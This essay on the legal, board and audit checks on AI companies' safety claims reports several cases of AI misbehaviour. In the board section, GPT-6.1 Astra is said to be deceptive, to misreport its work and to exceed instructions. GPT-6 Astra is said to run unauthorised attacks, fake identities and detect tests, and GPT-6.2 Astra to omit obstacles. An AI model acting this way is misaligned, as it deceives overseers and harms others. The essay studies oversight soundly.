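Suppose an AI company writes on its launch page, "Safety guides everything we do," and further down, "Our monitor checked every action our coding agents took inside the company this year." In fact, the monitor was off for three weeks in May, and the head of safety learned this from a weekly report.

The first statement is probably puffery. A company can care about safety and still have a faulty monitor, so the three-week gap does not prove the statement false. The FTC would probably ignore it too, unless the surrounding text gave it a more definite meaning. For example, if the statement appeared above a chart headed "Zero unmonitored actions", a customer could reasonably read the two together as a factual claim.

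The second statement is false, and the monitor's logs would prove it. It is also explicit and about safety, so the FTC could presume that it mattered to customers. The company could argue that customers cared only about the finished product, not the company's internal monitoring, but it would have to overcome the FTC's presumption.

An investor would have a harder case. They would have to show that the gap mattered to the company's value, perhaps because a large bank had made monitoring a condition of its contract. They would also have to connect the false sentence to somebody who knew about the gap, which would be easy if the head of safety had approved the page but difficult if a marketing employee had written it and nobody who had seen the weekly report had checked it. Finally, they would need a loss, such as a fall in the share price when the truth came out. If the price did not move,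 the investor would probably have no claim.

Suppose the company also claimed that its agents were "safer than a human engineer". The Cruise investors' challenge to a similar comparison failed because they had no data about people. The FTC can contest such a claim more directly by asking what evidence the company had at the time. Its order against Evolv, which sells weapons-detection scanners, bars unsupported claims about detection and false alarms. Everything-PR interprets the case as a warning that a comparison with an existing product, such as a metal detector, needs its own evidence.

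### Cases over exaggerated AI products

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases over deceptive uses of AI. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen further cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities. One concerned Workado, which said its software for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the law firm Benesch, the FTC found it was 53% accurate, little better than chance. Workado paid no penalty but had to stop making the claim and notify its customers. In another case, the FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company's operators would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

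The FTC has also narrowed its approach. It set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and said a tool should not be illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. According to Mondaq, the agency now focuses on false claims about what AI products do. Those claims are the main concern here, so the change does little to weaken the case for using section 5.

The SEC has brought similar cases on behalf of investors. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) traces them to Theranos, the blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million on false claims about its analyser. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 to settle accusations that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have. The former head of Kubient, which sold AI software for detecting advertising fraud, went to prison for fabricating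 the product's results.

Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help. According to the government, the automation rate was "effectively zero", and contract workers in the Philippines and Romania placed many orders by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial instead of settling, so the limits of this kind of liability remain unclear.

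The SEC can also act without accusing anyone of a deliberate lie. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleges that a startup carelessly misrepresented its prospects while raising over $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people. The startup allegedly claimed to have a customer waiting list that did not exist. It and its founder settled without admitting the allegations.

Nearly all these defendants were small companies accused of overstating what a product could do, and often a simple check would have exposed them. An investigator could visit Nate's call centre or rerun Workado's accuracy test. No equally simple check would show whether a frontier model poses "very low" alignment risk. The cases are good evidence that existing law works against companies that invent abilities for their products, but they do not show that it works against doubtful safety arguments.

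Private lawsuits are increasing. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions by investors in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Of the 2026 suits, seven concerned AI development and five involved data centres. Lawyers clearly think AI companies are worth suing, although many of the suits counted have nothing to do with safety and a filing does not prove wrongdoing.

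Regulators have also turned to larger companies. The SEC is examining AI companies' disclosures amid fears of an investment bubble, according to *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026). Curi reported that the FTC demanded marketing materials and safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

### Delay, silence and vague language

Deception cases often arrive too late to prevent harm. Saniger allegedly misled investors between 2019 and 2022, but the SEC did not charge him until April 2025. The Cruise investors sued over statements going back to early 2021, but only after a pedestrian had been badly hurt. If a false safety claim helped a dangerous model reach the public, a judgment three years later might compensate shareholders, but it could not undo an attack carried out with the model.

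Defenders of existing law can reply that the FTC doesn't have to wait for an injury, because it only needs to show that a claim is likely to mislead. It can also demand information without alleging a violation, as it did in September 2025 with companies that offer companion chatbots. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company check its claims in advance, and Fleischaker advises businesses to keep the test results that support each claim from the time they make it. This reply is good for products already on sale but weaker for models that only a company's own staff use, since the company may have made no claims about them.

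Silence is often lawful. Rule 10b-5 covers an omission only if it makes another of the company's statements misleading. The FTC also acknowledges that an omission may not be deceptive even if the missing information would help consumers. A company that has never tested whether its model can help with biological weapons can often avoid the subject.

Once a company makes a statement, it has less freedom to choose what to leave out. Suppose OpenAI had published the halved number of flags for GPT-6 Astra but left out the evidence that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. The number would still have been accurate, but a regulator could have argued that it was misleading without that evidence. Disclosure laws and the general law work better together, because disclosure laws can force a company to address subjects it would prefer to avoid, and the general law can then help to punish false or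 misleading answers.

A company might also protect itself by saying as little as possible. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, say "the safer course" is to use plain, nontechnical language that courts are less likely to measure against a definition. They also note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. A company that followed this advice might replace "our monitor checked every action" with "we take monitoring seriously", which would make the company harder to sue but tell its customers almost nothing.

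One reply is that a company can safely be precise if it tells the truth. "Our monitor ran all year except for three weeks in May" is useful and hard to challenge. Some customers will also insist on details. A hospital choosing between two models can ask for exact terms in its contract, since a promise to take monitoring seriously is of little use to it. Securities law also has a safe harbour for some forecasts, which reduces the legal risk of speaking about the future.

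These replies are convincing where a customer or a statute requires a specific answer, but less so for the many safety statements that companies volunteer. A precise claim exposes the company to a lawsuit if an engineer later finds a gap in the logs, while a vague one does it little harm unless customers notice the difference. Liability alone will therefore probably make voluntary safety statements more cautious and less informative, which strengthens the case for laws that specify what companies must publish.

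## Have boards stopped their own executives?

The main argument for relying on boards is that they can act before a launch, while lawsuits usually come after the harm. That argument depends on whether directors have ever done so. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs in 2026, but those decisions support the argument only if directors overruled executives who wanted to go ahead. If executives made the decisions themselves, that shows they took the danger seriously that time, but not what would happen if they stopped taking it seriously.

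### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which then controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors voted for this: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whom the four also removed as chair of the board. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

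In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that OpenAI's directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the company's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about its safety processes. Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman had told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that Toner had asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

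If that report is right, Toner, a director, caught a false safety claim by asking for a document, which few outsiders could have done. But the example also shows how much the board relied on what Altman told it, since nobody would have noticed the false claim if she had not asked.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the offer unless the board resigned. OpenAI announced Altman's return late the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors,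 Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Another board might still be able to remove a popular chief executive. These directors had told employees almost nothing about their reasons, so staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. Many also stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. A board that could show staff documents might have kept more employees on its side, though perhaps not enough.

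### What the law firm and the witnesses added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it removed Altman, but his conduct had not required removal. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

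A board cannot properly judge any launch if it cannot trust its chief executive's account of safety approvals. However, the directors had not concluded that a particular model was too dangerous to release, so this was not a case of a board blocking a launch.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors at their request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared what Altman would do if he found out. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of the stories with the people they were about, and he agreed that the process had been rushed.

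The outside directors therefore depended on two executives who took the risk of informing them secretly, and much of the information was second-hand. An internal audit unit could have checked the claims against the company's records and given the directors firmer evidence to show staff and investors. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to pass whistleblowers' reports to directors every quarter, but an executive would still have to decide to make a report.

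OpenAI's board in 2023 was fairly independent, because none of its three outside directors owned shares in the company. Their successors have more complicated interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general. Altman alone has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. A long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's need for chips and so cost him money, though his stake doesn't prove that he would judge a safety question badly.

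### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also went beyond its instructions without checking back.

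Cancelling the launch of Astra 6.1 was costly for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the decision came the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so the cancellation is less likely to have been a publicity stunt.

Saachi Jain, the manager who heads safety systems at OpenAI, gave the public explanation. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and describing its work to users. Neither Stanciuc nor Jackson mentions a vote by the board or its Safety and Security Committee, so it appears that OpenAI's management restrained itself.

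OpenAI presented its decision to slow training in August in much the same way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause as something "we" did and never mentions the board or the committee. It also says that if a monitor detects a model crossing a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Part-time directors could not respond that quickly, so it makes sense to leave these decisions to staff, but the directors then learn about an emergency from the people who handled it.

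The committee may still have influenced the September decision. Jain's colleagues could have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to reject it. Or the committee could have refused permission and let the company announce the decision as its own. Either would be evidence that the check works, but outsiders could not tell either from a decision that managers made alone.

The two formal requests for a delay in Zico Kolter's testimony are one reason to take these possibilities seriously. They are the best available evidence that the committee challenges management over releases, and they would give managers a reason to anticipate objections. However, a request for a delay is weaker than a refusal. Managers who already had doubts might have welcomed a request, which would have tested the committee's power only if management was determined to launch.

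The committee's reliance on company leaders for information is also a potential weakness. Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reported that when OpenAI gave the committee its oversight role in 2024, company leaders were to brief it on safety tests before major launches. If Jain's team had described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults more gently, the committee might have had no reason to object.

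Outside tests can help with this. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Jackson describes it inventing fake identities to deceive software developers and using false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A committee that read this report would have had good reason to ask whether GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, met the standard that its successor had failed to meet.

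The question arose again in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it left out known obstacles more often when describing its work. Jain had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault, though the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been milder. OpenAI has not published a numerical threshold for honesty, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new model met the September standard or someone had relaxed it.

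Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that no private company should make such decisions, because a less careful rival could launch its own model. An effective board would only partly answer this objection, since it could restrain OpenAI's executives but not Google's or Meta's.

### Paul Christiano's seat

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, six days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and 19 days before the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI attributed the cancellation to the test results and did not mention him.

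He is well qualified to question what managers tell the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit research group and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government, but in that job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This removes a conflict of interest, but the government loses his expertise in evaluating models.

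Christiano has also criticised OpenAI publicly, which suggests that he does not depend on Altman's approval. When he was appointed, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. By November he was warning that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

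OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2 Astra that month. Christiano may have thought this release acceptable, since most of the danger he describes comes from future systems. Or he may have objected and lost. He has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote there. His appointment improved the committee's expertise and independence, but the committee has not yet shown that it will overrule management.

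The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 failed partly because they did not explain themselves. Christiano can publicly explain the technical reasons for a delay, and employees who respect his research might listen. That would make it harder for executives to turn staff against the board, though he would have to avoid revealing confidential information.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident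 had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "proactively".

The passage does not identify the "we" who made the decision. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent precautions as voluntary and unilateral, meaning no law or agreement with rivals required them. The board may have approved the delay, or even proposed it. But nothing in Amodei's account suggests that directors forced it on reluctant executives, and he had been publicly calling for slower development since September. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the board's power from the delay, because nobody is known to have resisted it.

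Anthropic's rules have also let executives decide first. Under the 2024 version of its safety framework, the chief executive and the official in charge of the framework decided whether to deploy a model, then had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The directors would have heard about a risky launch in time to object, but to stop it they would have had to reverse a decision rather than withhold approval, which is harder for a director with any doubts about their own technical judgement.

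The effect of the delay also seems small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a large difference is plausible because Anthropic is delaying only one stage of work on one model, while its smaller-scale research and its rivals' projects continue. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which gives the group's wider assessment, welcomes Amodei's essay but says it does not go far enough.

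The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so its precision should not be taken too seriously. The forecasters want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. They think making the risk very small would take many years.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since six weeks can set a company back in a close race without much changing when the world faces the danger. The setback to the company matters more for judging boards. Executives may accept a six-week delay on their own, but directors would probably have to insist on one long enough to lose the company its lead. There is no public case of an AI company's directors doing that.

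### What the minutes would show

Companies rarely publish board minutes, and they have some good reasons. Directors may speak more freely in private, and a published discussion of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But without the minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's committee voted on GPT-6.1 Astra, what managers had recommended, or whether any Anthropic director wanted a longer delay. They also cannot know how often directors objected and then gave way.

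The lack of publicly known refusals is weak evidence that boards never refuse. In a made-up example where a committee blocks one in ten proposed releases and the company discloses one in five of those refusals, there is only about an 18% chance that the public has heard of any refusal after ten proposals.

OpenAI could settle most of the uncertainty by publishing a short record of each proposed release, giving the date the committee received the safety evidence, what management recommended, what the committee decided and whether it attached conditions. If management recommended a launch and the committee decided against it, the record would show a board overruling its executives. OpenAI could publish the record months later and leave out the technical details. For the two delays Kolter described, it could name the models and say whether managers had already wanted more time.

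Even this record would miss cases in which managers dropped a plan because they expected a refusal. To find those, an investigator would need earlier drafts of management's recommendations and the messages between managers and the committee. California's attorney general could ask about them at the quarterly meetings with OpenAI, and METR's evaluators could raise similar questions at Anthropic. Either could report whether directors had changed a decision while keeping the directors' comments private.

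Delaware law also lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect board minutes and the papers directors received, but the company can demand confidentiality. An Anthropic shareholder might use this right to find out what directors knew about a false safety claim. It is less useful at OpenAI, because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders.

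A resignation could also reveal a dispute. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows the reason, the company must disclose the circumstances within four business days. It must also file any letter the director wrote about the disagreement. This rule now covers Anthropic and would cover OpenAI's company board if OpenAI went public. It would not directly cover a director such as Christiano, who sits only on the Foundation's board.

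## Do auditors report honestly on the companies that pay them?

A director who doubts an executive's account of a model's safety can turn to an outside auditor. But in most industries, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm, so an auditor can lose income by reporting honestly. AI audits are too new to show how much this matters. The most rigorous evidence comes from a study of factory pollution in India.

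### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

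The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
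- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under the old rules, without having warned the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

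Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

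The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not simply come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, while 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

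About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest audits probably affected the dirtiest plants most because those plants had the most reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

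The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks all began together. Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still attract business. When the accuracy bonus started a year later, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not test it with a separate random group.

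### Accountants and credit ratings

Companies listed in the United States still choose and pay their financial auditors, but since the Enron scandal the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the auditors' work. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) 

compares auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, all of them auditing foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

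The threat of inspection seems to help even when clients pay the auditors, as they did in both groups. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse them. Inspection also has not solved the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that the board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of inattention to detail and of box-ticking that could miss larger problems.

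Enron also shows how other work for a client can compromise an auditor. The company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and the firm ended up checking arrangements it had helped to design. One of OpenAI's embedded assessors, Goodfire, could face a mild version of this problem, because it helps debug the training it is there to examine.

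Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and many charge the borrower for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency they paid and from one that investors paid. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team.

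### An auditor's sums

A simple model shows why these reforms might work. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million in future profit from each of three clients and discovers a serious fault at one of them. If the auditor reports the fault, there is a 60% chance that the client will switch auditors, so reporting it costs an expected $6 million. If the auditor hides the fault and is caught, it loses its licence and all $30 million of future profit, and pays $10 million in fines. With a 5% chance of being caught, hiding the fault costs an expected $2 million, so a purely selfish auditor would hide it.

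In general, an auditor can expect to gain financially from hiding a fault when *qV* is greater than *pL*. Here *q* is the chance of losing the client after an honest report, *V* is what the client is worth, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss if exposed. With these numbers, reporting honestly is the better financial choice once the chance of exposure rises above 15%.

| Who chooses the auditor | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of hiding the fault | Selfish choice |
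|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 5% | $6 million | $2 million | Hide it |
| The company | 20% | $6 million | $8 million | Report it |
| An outside body | 5% | Nothing | $2 million | Report it, unless the company offers a bribe above $2 million |
| An outside body | 20% | Nothing | $8 million | Report it, unless the company offers a bribe above $8 million |

An auditor with more clients has more to lose from exposure. An auditor with only one client would benefit from honesty only if the chance of exposure were above 30%, while for an auditor with ten clients, about 5% would be enough. This is the usual argument for trusting large audit firms, but it assumes that the firm's interests guide the decision. A partner whose own career depends on one big client may behave more like an auditor with only one client.

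Rechecking 20% of reports gives a lying auditor a 20% chance of exposure only if every recheck reveals the lie. If half of them do, the chance falls to 10% and hiding the fault becomes worthwhile again. Repeat checks worked well in Gujarat because a second technician could measure the same chimney with the same method about ten days later. An evaluator could recheck some AI claims in much the same way, such as a claim that a monitor was running in May. But if one evaluator called a model's alignment risk "very low" and another called it "moderate", nobody could infer that the first had lied.

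The model also assumes that auditors calculate their interests, but some researchers think the bias is mostly unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others arguing that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of the bias, whatever its source. However, each of those auditors' visits to a plant lasted about a day, and evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months have more time to absorb its point of view.

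### Who has power over AI evaluators

AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, and they pay some of them. METR runs on donations, so it has little to gain financially from flattering a company, although companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could also lose its donors' trust if someone discovered it had hidden a fault.

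Evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money, and a developer can usually refuse to renew that access. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could also decline individual requests during METR's eleven-week assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardise future access. Even evaluators with no selfish motive might soften a report this year to keep the access they need to catch a worse danger next year. A legal right to continued access would remove that temptation, but paying evaluators from a central pool would not.

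Company involvement can also make a test less reliable without anyone falsifying the results. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to its questions and many of the answers. Even if a company never trains a model on such questions, it can favour the methods or versions that happen to do well on them.

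There are also very few evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while the British government's institute reported more than 100 technical staff. The shortage gives METR some bargaining power, since a company that dismissed it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. But it also makes Gujarat's reforms harder to copy. Random assignment does little if only three organisations can do the work, and a repeat check requires a second qualified team with the same access.

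Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Practical problems take up some of that time. Companies may limit how many questions evaluators can put to a model each hour, and software faults may not appear until a test has been running for hours. A company may also update the model halfway through, which makes the earlier results useless. METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in a single month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It did have access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

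A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This weakens any audit that relies on testing, even if the evaluator is honest and has plenty of time.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of an evaluator publishing a finding that a company had asked it to suppress. Some contracts have made this nearly impossible by giving the company a veto over publication. But evaluators have published findings that companies probably disliked.

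In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research. It concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

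Anthropic is not known to have opposed publication, so this does not prove that METR would defy a company. But it is encouraging that Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later. In terms of the model, the chance of losing the client after an honest report was lower than one might fear. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had a reputation for openness to protect. By the autumn it was also publicly promising closer outside scrutiny, so dismissing its best-known critic would have been embarrassing. A company that cares less about appearing open might respond differently.

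Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

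Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. But METR had not asked to try those models itself, and its access to records and staff exceeded its expectations, so the redactions look like the more serious limitation. They are also not inevitable, since METR said in its spring report on the four companies that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

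For its 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. It still warned that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. An honest evaluator can therefore approve a false claim if the company controls what the evaluator sees. The Gujarat researchers solved a different problem, because their auditors could measure the pollution themselves and only needed a reason to report it.

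### Could a weak audit be worse than none?

Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led audits and standards "lack credibility and undermine other efforts". Companies can shape the standards to suit themselves, and fixed standards quickly go out of date as models change. A company that passes such an audit can still present itself as independently checked. Customers may then become less cautious, and lawmakers may see less need for a stricter system.

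Aviation provides some support for this concern. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the US regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Airlines and passengers had relied on an official approval that was less independent than it appeared.

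Brundage and colleagues reply that without private audits, the public would mostly have to trust the companies' own accounts. Governments could still punish negligent auditors, and stating each audit's level of assurance would let readers know how much the auditor had checked.

Whether a weak audit misleads people depends on how much they know about it. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the old audits were unreliable, and the regulator mostly ignored them. The audits wasted money but fooled few of those involved. Most users of an AI product know far less about how evaluators work, so they are more like the 737 MAX's passengers. The reply is convincing for a report like METR's, which prominently discloses what the company removed. It is much less convincing for a certificate or a badge on a launch page, because few customers will look up what the auditor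 was allowed to see.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Manheim and colleagues want an independent board to set and update audit standards, while Brundage and colleagues want a public-interest body to supervise private auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports both proposals, because the reform kept the private audit firms but stopped the factories from choosing and paying them.

A supervisory body for AI audits could start by having a second team recheck a random fifth of the factual findings. The second team would need access to the original records, because if it saw only the files the company had selected for the first team, it would probably repeat the same mistakes. The supervisory body could also assign evaluators to companies for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, and an auditor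 of a frontier developer would need that time.

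## How accurate are safety statements that no outsider has checked?

Nobody yet rechecks a random sample of frontier developers' safety statements, so any estimate of how often these statements are wrong would be a guess. But outsiders can compare a company's statements with its later conduct and with facts that emerge after an accident or a lawsuit. This catches only errors that come to light, though it gives auditors and regulators some idea of what to check first.

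### Grading companies from their documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison, the AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it treats whistleblowers. The evidence came from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, each choosing how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

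| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
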